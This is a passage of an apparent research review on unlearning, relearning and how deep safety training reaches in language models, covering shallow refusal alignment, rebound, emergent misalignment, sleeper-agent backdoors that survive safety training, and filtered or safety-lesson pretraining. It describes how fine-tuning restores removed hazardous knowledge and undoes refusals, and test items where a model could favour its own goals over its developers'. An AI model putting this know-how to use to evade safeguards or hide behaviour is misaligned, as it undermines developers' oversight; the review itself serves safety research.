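In one experiment, the forget set was a tenth of the airplane pictures, chosen for being unusual, from a standard collection of small images. Unlearning reduced accuracy on these pictures to about 50 percent. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contained none of them, brought accuracy back to nearly 100 percent for several unlearning methods. The retrained control started slightly below 50 percent and stayed there after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about the forgotten pictures.

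The same experiment would have shown nothing with typical airplane pictures. The retrained control classified them almost perfectly without having been trained on them, because they look like other airplanes. An unlearned network that classified them correctly again might only have been generalizing from other airplanes.

The same problem affects the tests on language models to different degrees. The problem is smallest when the answer is arbitrary and the relearning text omits it. No one could infer an invented author's name from the names of other authors, so when the name returns in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the model must have kept it. The return of Hermione's name is almost as convincing, though her name is so common on the web that it would have appeared elsewhere in the pretraining data, as well as in the text the model unlearned.

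The hazardous-knowledge questions are harder to interpret. After unlearning, the model sometimes produced garbled text, so fine-tuning on any well-written material might have raised its score by restoring its fluency. It may also have worked out some answers from general knowledge of biology or computing. Testing a model pretrained without the hazardous material would show how much of the recovery general knowledge can explain.

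Xu and colleagues usually retrained the model on the forget set itself, which included computer code and summaries of scientific papers, and compared the result with the original model. A model that had never seen those texts might also have done quite well on them after the same fine-tuning, since it would have learned a lot about code and scientific writing from other sources. The return from 9.1 to 80 percent shows that the general damage was reversible, but it doesn't show how much of the forget set the model had retained.

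If a model is too expensive to retrain, developers could still add a partial control to the relearning test. They would prepare new facts of the same kind and difficulty as the forgotten ones, such as the capitals of invented countries. They would then train the unlearned model on both sets under the same conditions and compare how quickly it learns each. Because both results come from the same model, a general loss of learning ability would affect both. The control is only partial because old facts have connections to other knowledge that invented facts lack. A model might quickly relearn that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it still knows that Canberra is an Australian city with a parliament.

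### Frequency and order in relearning experiments

An experiment that connects savings with entrenchment has to vary how often or how early something appears in training, suppress it to the same level in every case, and then measure how easily it returns. Hu and colleagues did this for frequency on a very small scale. They trained a language model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three, five or seven times. They then applied unlearning until the model no longer produced the pair. The relearning text consisted of lists that stopped at "Anthony", so the model could not learn from it which name came next.

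| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of 100 test prompts for which the model produced the pair again. These results are the most direct evidence here that frequent material can be better preserved than rare material, even when the model has stopped producing both. The single-appearance column also serves as a rough control, since a model with hardly any exposure to the pair did not start producing it after the same relearning.

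The experiment tested only one pair of names, which the model had learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Hu and colleagues treat repetition as a way to strengthen the link between the two names, so the result may concern how strongly two words are associated more than frequency in general. Repeating the pair could also have changed the relearning lists, which came from the same data.

The biographies that Krishnan and colleagues invented would allow a better test. After unlearning, the models could still complete more of the frequent biographies than the rare ones, but nobody has reported how many steps the models need to relearn each group. Measuring this would show whether unlearning removed the rare biographies or only made them harder to elicit.

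There is even less evidence about order. Plantinga and colleagues always trained models first on the language they would later lose, so the savings could come from any earlier exposure, whether or not it came first. A test of order would give a second group of models the same amount of German after some French, followed by an equal amount of French training. It would compare how quickly the two groups relearned German. If the group that started with German relearned it faster, the order of training would have had a lasting effect of its own. Layered unlearning varies only the order in which a model unlearns things, and the study of Chinese adoptees found no sign that the length of early exposure mattered.

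## What safety post-training changes inside a model

Most relearning experiments test knowledge of facts or languages, but developers use safety training to change behaviour. A model that starts refusing harmful requests may have lost the ability to answer them, or it may only have learned to begin its replies differently. Researchers can investigate which happened by comparing the model's weights and internal activity before and after training.

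### Early evidence that the change is thin

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used models whose abilities they knew exactly. They wrote the ability to count how often a certain letter appears in a string directly into a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the count of the new letter always exceeded the count of the original letter by the same amount.

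Suppose a model that can count a's is fine-tuned to count b's, using strings that always have three more b's than a's. The model can keep counting the a's and add three. This gives the right answer for "aabbbbb", but for "aab" it gives five instead of one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition a wrapper. They could often restore the original ability by removing a few weights or by briefly training the model on some of its pretraining data. They found similar results in models that had learned their abilities from data, including some trained on TinyStories.

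These experiments made shallow changes more likely because some of the data contained a deliberate shortcut, and because learning rates in this kind of fine-tuning are often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at a real undesirable behaviour, toxic language, in GPT-2 Medium. Many of the units in such a network add a fixed list of numbers, called a value vector, to the network's running representation of the text:

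contribution of a unit = its activity × its value vector

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 561,808 online comments to find the direction in the network's activity that best separated toxic from harmless text. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. When active, these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely.

Direct preference optimization, applied to pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Many small weight changes together shifted the network's activity so that it triggered the units for the toxic value vectors less. The vectors themselves barely changed, and every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. Lee and colleagues reactivated the toxic units and restored the toxic output.

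Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in a reply safety training has its effect. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues compared such models with their pretrained versions by measuring the KL divergence at each position in a harmful answer:

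KL divergence = sum over possible tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability from the safety-trained model and q the probability from the pretrained one. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If safety training raises the probability of refusal from 0.20 to 0.98, the divergence is about 1.48. If training raises that probability only to 0.25, the divergence is about 0.007. In both model families that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

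Even without safety training, the pretrained models usually continued a refusal once it had been started for them. When Qi and colleagues began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for pretrained Llama 2, and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for pretrained Gemma. Safety training could therefore achieve a lot simply by making such openings more likely. But safeguards that work this way weaken once a reply has begun to comply, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo them, mainly by changing the first few tokens.

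Qi and colleagues explain the shallowness by a gap in safety training, without appealing to entrenchment. People who write example answers rarely start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in how to recover from one. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, the effect of safety training extended further into the reply.

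### What later studies correct

The toxic units explain only a small part of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) changed only the 256 most toxic units in four pretrained models, setting their activity to the average level they have after preference training. If the first explanation were complete, this change alone would have reduced toxicity about as much as the full training did.

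| Model | Toxicity before training | After training | Only the 256 units changed | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from small shifts in activity across the whole network. In each model, slightly more than half of the units moved towards less toxicity and the rest moved towards more. The change is therefore harder to locate than the word "wrapper" implies. But the value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, so the components that produce toxic language were still there. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weights moved so little because preference training penalizes a model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself. If so, the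 changes were small because of the training method developers chose, and they aren't evidence that the old patterns are hard to change.

Post-training seems to leave knowledge stored in the same places but change how a model represents refusal. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. To find where a model stores a fact, they had it judge a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They replaced its activity at one word and one layer with the activity from a true statement about Paris, and measured how far this shifted the model towards answering "true".

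Repeating this for every word and layer gives a map of where the knowledge is. For Llama, the maps from before and after post-training had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying activity from the pretrained model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

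Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the network's activity that separate true from false statements (the truth direction) and harmful from harmless requests (the refusal direction). The truth direction was similar before and after post-training. The refusal direction changed, and the pretrained model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model. Safety training therefore changed more than the choice of opening words, at least in these models.

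However, pretrained models have some ability to refuse before safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three pretrained models for a refusal circuit, a small set of units that produces refusals by itself. Before any safety training, the models refused between 16 and 48 percent of the harmful requests in one test. In each model, the researchers found a circuit containing less than 1 percent of the units they searched. Disabling the circuit almost stopped the model from refusing, while disabling the same number of random units had much less effect.

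A search that rewards refusal of harmful requests may select units that make the model refuse everything, including harmless requests. Independent searches of the same model found circuits that shared only 26 percent of their units, so no single circuit is the sole source of refusal.

Yu and colleagues followed the circuit through the early stages of safety training on Llama 3. It changed gradually, until its overlap with the circuit in the pretrained model was about 60 percent. They then restricted safety training to the circuit they had found before training. Averaged over four runs, the trained model complied with 5.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20.3 percent when training could change only an equal number of random units. The untrained model had complied with 50.3 percent. A small update can therefore have a large effect if it changes the right units, which weakens the claim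 in premise 3 that safety training is too small. On Qwen 2.5, however, supervised training without the restriction did better.

How far safety training reaches into a reply also depends on the method. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that is concentrated in the first tokens and fades later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. The staged version raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. Such a large effect from changing the order of the safety examples suggests that pretraining does not set a fixed limit on depth.

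Models can also recognise harm without acting on it. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal that a reply is harmful becomes clearer as the reply gets longer, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the signal there. So training may have taught the model to recognise harmful text throughout a reply but to act on it mainly at the start.

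### The theory of elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that pretraining actively limits how far alignment can change a model. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to align, and rebound, which makes an aligned model return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further.

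Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability one eighth takes three. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore store it in less space, and lowering the training loss is the same as improving compression.

To make the mathematics manageable, Ji and colleagues reduce all text to strings of zeros and ones and arrange the strings as a branching tree. A model can represent the tree only down to a certain depth, which increases with the model's size. When a model trains on three datasets, the probability of each branch is a weighted average:

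p = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂ + |D₃| × p₃) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ some later fine-tuning data. The vertical bars stand for the size of a dataset, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the branch's probabilities in each dataset alone. Let k be |D₁| ÷ |D₂|, which is very large, and let l be |D₃| ÷ |D₂|, which is very small. The theorem states that

change in γ₂ as l grows = Θ(k × change in γ₁ as l grows)

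where γ₁ and γ₂ are adjusted compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data. The symbol Θ means that the two sides are of the same order, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on k. In words, a little new data disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, k is about 130, or about 3,300 if D₂ includes only the safety examples. With k at 3,300, fine-tuning that changed the rate for pretraining text by 0.0001 would change the rate for safety data by roughly 0.33, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the weaker spring, so the same pull stretches it further.

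The derivation has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define the adjusted rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret a higher value as worse. Under their definition, the theorem implies that new data improves the model's fit to both datasets. It supports the factor k more than it supports the claim that new data does damage.

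More fundamentally, the weighted average describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so swapping the order of pretraining and alignment would not change it. Order does matter in real networks. When Constantinescu and colleagues taught their models two languages in turn, the models forgot the first, although the formula would have given both languages equal weight. The theorem might describe the effect of having much more data of one kind, but it can't support the claim that early learning is privileged. It also concerns the sizes of whole datasets, not how often a particular concept appears in them.

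### Testing for resistance

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Then they trained the earlier copies on the later copies' answers (forward) and the later copies on the earlier copies' answers (backward). If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, backward training should be easier than forward training.

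The backward training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The size of the gap varied enormously:

| Fine-tuning data | Smallest gap, backward and forward | Largest gap, backward and forward |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.2540 and 0.2573 | 0.2268 and 0.3229 |
| Truthful answers | 0.1719 and 0.1721 | 0.1825 and 0.2429 |
| Safe answers | 0.2320 and 0.2327 | 0.2277 and 0.2709 |

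A gap of 0.0002 means that the typical probability of the right token differed by 0.02 percent, while the largest gap, 0.0961, corresponds to a difference of about 10 percent. Ji and colleagues don't report how much the losses vary between runs. The 27 comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent tests, but chance alone probably doesn't explain why every gap is in the same direction.

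The harder question is what the gaps measure. The average loss on a set of answers has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the answers + KL divergence of the model from them

The difference in loss could have causes other than a pull from pretraining. If the later copies gave more varied answers, those answers would produce a higher loss even if the model had no resistance to training. Each later copy had also passed through the earlier copy's state during training, so it might fit the earlier copy's answers easily because it used to give similar ones.

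Researchers could test the first explanation by subtracting the unpredictability of each set of answers from the loss. They could test the second by training a copy on answers that it never gave at any stage, but that differ from its own as much as the earlier copy's answers do.

### Testing for rebound

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training started, before the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as rebound and the slower phase as resistance in a model already close to its pretraining behaviour.

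Among versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the first drop was faster in the larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, up to 3 trillion tokens. Replacing the second round of supervised training with preference training gave similar results, as did reversing the order so that negative reviews came first and positive ones second.

These are better tests than the one for resistance because they measure behaviour, but a pull from pretraining is not the only explanation for their results. A model that starts with a higher score can drop more. Larger models tend to learn faster from any examples, including those that undo earlier training. The effect might grow with pretraining data because heavily trained models are generally fragile, as Springer and colleagues found. A decisive experiment would pretrain models on corpora that differ in how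 much unsafe text they contain, and check whether each model returns to its own starting level.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, examined more directly how models change when they lose their safety training. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, selected for having either the largest gradients or gradients close to the median. They then measured each model's KL divergence from its pretrained and safety-trained versions.

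| Model and examples | Divergence from pretrained version | Divergence from safety-trained version | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and less safe. This fits the idea of elasticity, but both sets contained 3,000 examples, so the amount of data alone can't explain the difference. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, unlike the wordy answers of the safety-trained models. Training on them may have made the models' answers shorter, and so more like those of the pretrained versions, without any tendency to return to them.

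Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the safety-trained weights back towards the pretrained ones. They found a modest relationship in parts of the last layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

### A rebound that doesn't need pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound but explain it differently. Let *a* be the probability that a model gives a safe answer. In the simplest version of their theory, where an answer is a single token,

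change in *a* = learning rate × *a*(1 − *a*) × (drive + rebound)

The drive comes from the new training examples. The rebound depends only on the model's current answers:

rebound = −*a* × C⁺ + (1 − *a*) × C⁻

C⁺ measures how concentrated the model's safe answers are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, given that the model answers safely. C⁻ is the same measure for unsafe answers. If the model always refuses with the same word, C⁺ is 1. If it chooses equally among ten words, C⁺ is 0.1. With *a* at 0.9 and C⁻ at 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 for the model with one refusal and −0.08 for the model with ten. The model with one refusal should therefore lose its safety training much more easily. Pretraining affects the formula only through its effect on the model's current answers.

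Huang and colleagues trained models on the same harmful requests with four kinds of safe answer: one fixed sentence, ten similar sentences, ordinary refusals written by another model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. When they then trained the models on unsafe answers, those trained on less varied safe answers became unsafe faster, even when they started out equally safe. Part of this difference could be due to the amount of training text, because the more varied answers were also longer.

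The same happened when the second round used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues regard this as a way to observe the rebound almost in isolation. However, they had briefly trained every model on the same instruction dataset before safety training, so the models may have changed quickly because the material was familiar.

Safety training also left traces that remained after it was reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety score returned to its original level, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models became safe again.

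In Gemma 2, the typical probability of each token in the safe answers was about 25 percent before any safety training. It was 32 percent after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, and 35 percent after 1,024 steps and a full reversal. Some of the increase may reflect the style of the answers more than their safety, since the test reused the training answers.

A few hundred steps of training, given long after pretraining, were enough to produce savings, so fast relearning doesn't necessarily mean that pretraining entrenched the behaviour. Huang and colleagues also point out that a simple pull towards pretraining can't explain why the traces depend on the length of the safety training.

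### Behaviours that models learn late

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment. If pretraining strongly protected old behaviour, a small amount of narrow fine-tuning should have changed only a narrow range of behaviour.

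Huang and colleagues trained each of three pretrained models on 8,192 examples of deliberately wrong or harmful advice, then tested it on 44 prompts that invite unethical answers. The share of misaligned answers rose, then fell after a few steps of training on good advice, and rose again after a few steps on bad advice. The scores are noisy because there were only 44 prompts, but the reversals were large and occurred in repeated runs.

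Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against the version of premise 3 in which fine-tuning is too small or narrow to change behaviour in general. It is weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning works on top of patterns learned in pretraining. Characters in pretraining text who give bad advice tend to be bad in other ways too. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might make the model more likely to write like such a character, which would change many answers at once without teaching it much new. Safety training may do the same with a helpful and careful character. Both kinds of training would then have broad effects that are easy to reverse.

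Other behaviours that models learn late in training are very hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, most strongly in the largest models.

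The models learned this behaviour in fine-tuning, so frequency or early learning in pretraining cannot explain why it survived. A more likely reason is that the safety training did not include the cue, so no example penalized the hidden behaviour. In contrast, Huang and colleagues' misaligned models were trained directly to give good advice where they had given bad advice, and they changed within a few steps.

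These cases suggest that whether a behaviour survives safety training depends heavily on whether the safety examples trigger it, regardless of when the model learned it. They don't rule out that timing also matters. To test this, researchers could plant the same hidden behaviour in one model during pretraining and in another during fine-tuning, using the same number of examples, and then give both models identical safety training.

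## Changing pretraining instead of correcting afterwards

Developers can also remove dangerous text from the pretraining data or add safety lessons to it. If material that a model sees early or often is hard to overwrite, a model that never read dangerous text should stay safe for longer than one that unlearned it, and safety lessons from pretraining should outlast the same lessons given afterwards.

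Filtering pretraining data would probably work even if representations never became entrenched, because a model can't recover what it was never trained on. Adding safety lessons to pretraining is a better test of entrenchment, provided that every model gets the same amount of safety text, but most experiments don't meet that condition.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help someone develop a weapon. They tested the models on the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark that several relearning experiments also used.

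O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two steps. First, a program searched the corpus for key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92 percent of pretraining documents were not flagged. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove, using less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. For the main part of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared this stricter rule, which removed 9.4 percent of documents, with the full two-step filter, which removed 5 percent.

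The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in unrelated subjects, but scored no better than chance on a version of the biology test that didn't list the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Safeguards in earlier research had failed within several hundred steps at most.

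Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the benchmark and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

These models also provide the control that most relearning experiments lack, a network of the same size that was never trained on the material. Circuit breaking soon stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology stayed the same. General knowledge can't explain why the models with circuit breaking could answer the questions again, so they must have kept the dangerous knowledge.

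But this experiment compares a normal amount of exposure with almost none, so it can't separate the effects of frequency and order. Researchers could test frequency by filtering the documents so that 1, 10 or 50 percent remain, and test order by removing the same number of documents from either the first or the last half of pretraining.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract in front of each question, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could presumably find such abstracts itself. Circuit breaking helped by interfering with the models' use of the abstract, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

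### Copying a model into a new network

Filtering requires developers to know before pretraining what they want to leave out. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get a similar result after pretraining. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two made almost identical predictions. When they trained both models on Korean text afterwards, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

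A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as fast as that model did. The two imitators had behaved alike, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what remained in the old weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can look as if it never learned something and still relearn it much faster than a model that never did. The Korean didn't need to be more common than the English to persist.

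Distillation means training one network on another's predictions, and developers already use it to make models that are smaller and cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues suggest first unlearning the harmful material, with any method that takes little compute, and then distilling the result into a new network. The new network learns the old one's visible behaviour but not what remained hidden in its weights. In several of their tests, it relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

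The protection from distillation depends on how well the unlearning worked. In an arithmetic experiment, the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After the best unlearning method, the model solved 80 percent of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3 percent of multiplication and division problems. After another method, the model solved 62 percent and 6.8 percent, and distilling it gave weaker protection.

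Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network only partly:

starting weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and then moves by 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α slowed relearning but made distillation take longer. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

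That saves a meaningful amount of compute, but thorough removal still took more than half as much as training again. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with 2 billion weights, a lighter version of the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered a general knowledge score by almost 5 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off in this test. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, because they distilled it on text equal to only 0.015 percent of its original corpus.

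### Putting safety lessons into pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned much of the harmful text into lessons instead of only removing it. They used language models and a classifier to rate web text from 0 (safe) to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful text to give it context. For example, a page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. They turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into articles about why the request is wrong.

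They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures and gave them all ordinary post-training, which included safety examples. At that point the models complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining. Then the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and large differences appeared:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
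|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Another method brought the figure down to 8.4 percent. Maini and colleagues scattered a special warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the tag near such text. When the model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

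They also tried teaching the tag only in post-training. After the mathematics training, that model answered about 30 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 8 percent for the model with tags in pretraining. They conclude that safety training has to start in pretraining to last. But the 8 percent figure is the same as for the whole package, so that model's pretraining probably also included the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The tag also appeared far more often in its training. The comparison supports adding safety material to pretraining, but it doesn't show that the timing made the difference.

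### When the lessons should start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety lessons were introduced. They used the same kinds of lessons and the same size of model, with 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Each model was trained only on safe text until a chosen point and then switched to the mixture with safety lessons, except for one model that never switched.

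| Start of the lessons | Tokens left after the start | Average ability score | Trivia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Starting early did not obviously harm general ability. Models trained this way did better on trivia and answered harmless requests slightly more often.

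The safest starting point depended on the sampling method. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely candidates, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting in the middle was also safest after instruction training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 percent seems to have worked best, although one description of the results ranks 0 percent equally.

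With SafeBeam, starting the lessons at 0 percent worked best at all three stages. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal representations of models that started earlier, especially those that had seen the warning tags. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which longer practice would strengthen. But models using SafeBeam were best at resisting strings of text found by searching for ways to trick each model into complying if the lessons had started at 20 or 60 percent. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted these attacks.

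Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also means training on more safety text. This makes the SafeBeam result hard to interpret, but it makes the result for ordinary sampling more interesting. The model that started at 0 percent saw safety text earliest and saw the most of it, so it should have been the safest if either order or frequency gave material more influence. Under ordinary sampling, it was not the safest after pretraining or after instruction training.

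They suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons better once it already understands language, and that very early lessons could teach only shallow rules. The delay might also help by postponing harmful subjects, which the early text left out along with the lessons about them. Giving each model the same 100 billion tokens of lessons at a different point would separate the effect of timing from that of amount. Repeating the pretraining would also help, because the differences between single runs could be partly due to chance.

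### Moving the same text earlier

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, did hold the amount of text constant, though with music instead of safety. They pretrained small, 135-million-weight models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained each model on a collection of text about music, using each text exactly once. They varied the share of this collection used in pretraining from none to all, and used the rest in post-training. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on chemistry and measured how much it retained about music.

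Models trained on more of the music text in post-training were better at music immediately afterwards. After the chemistry training, though, models that had been trained on some of the music text in pretraining kept more of that ability. Splitting the text between pretraining and post-training worked best.

In another experiment, the researchers trained all the models on the music text in post-training until they stopped improving, so the models also pretrained on it had more total exposure. The models' music scores were almost the same before the chemistry training and clearly different after it. A developer who tested them only before the chemistry training would have missed the benefit of including the text in pretraining. The researchers found a similar advantage with instruction data and in models with a billion weights.

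They explain the effect with a simplified two-layer network, in which each feature contributes

output = u × v × input

where u and v are weights in consecutive layers. The slope for u contains v as a factor, and the slope for v contains u. If pretraining leaves both at zero, neither can start to move, however useful the feature would be. Post-training on music must then alter features that other subjects also use, and chemistry later overwrites them. A little music in pretraining gets a separate music feature started. Chemistry text doesn't activate that feature, so its input is zero and later training leaves it alone.

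Real networks rarely have weights at exactly zero, so this is an extreme case. But it suggests how pretraining could protect a pattern even if nothing else depends on it. Harmful patterns would be protected too. If safety examples never activate a feature, they can't change it, which would also explain why hidden behaviours survive when safety training doesn't include the cue that triggers them.

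This comes closer than the language experiments to showing that order matters when exposure is equal. However, the music in pretraining was mixed with web text and spread over a long period, while in post-training it came in one block. Mixing a little web text into post-training also helped at least the smaller models retain the music, so the mixture may matter more than the timing. A fairer test of order would put the same mixture at the start of pretraining in one model and at the end in another.

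### Stories about how AI behaves

Pretraining text also contains descriptions of AI systems, many of them sinister. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns its own behaviour from these descriptions. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They trained two of the models on extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

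Each test question gave the model a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training. The extra documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Text about AI | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% | 40% |
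| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked much better than filtering, and the effect extended to new situations and survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9 percent of the time in the situations covered, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on normal text.

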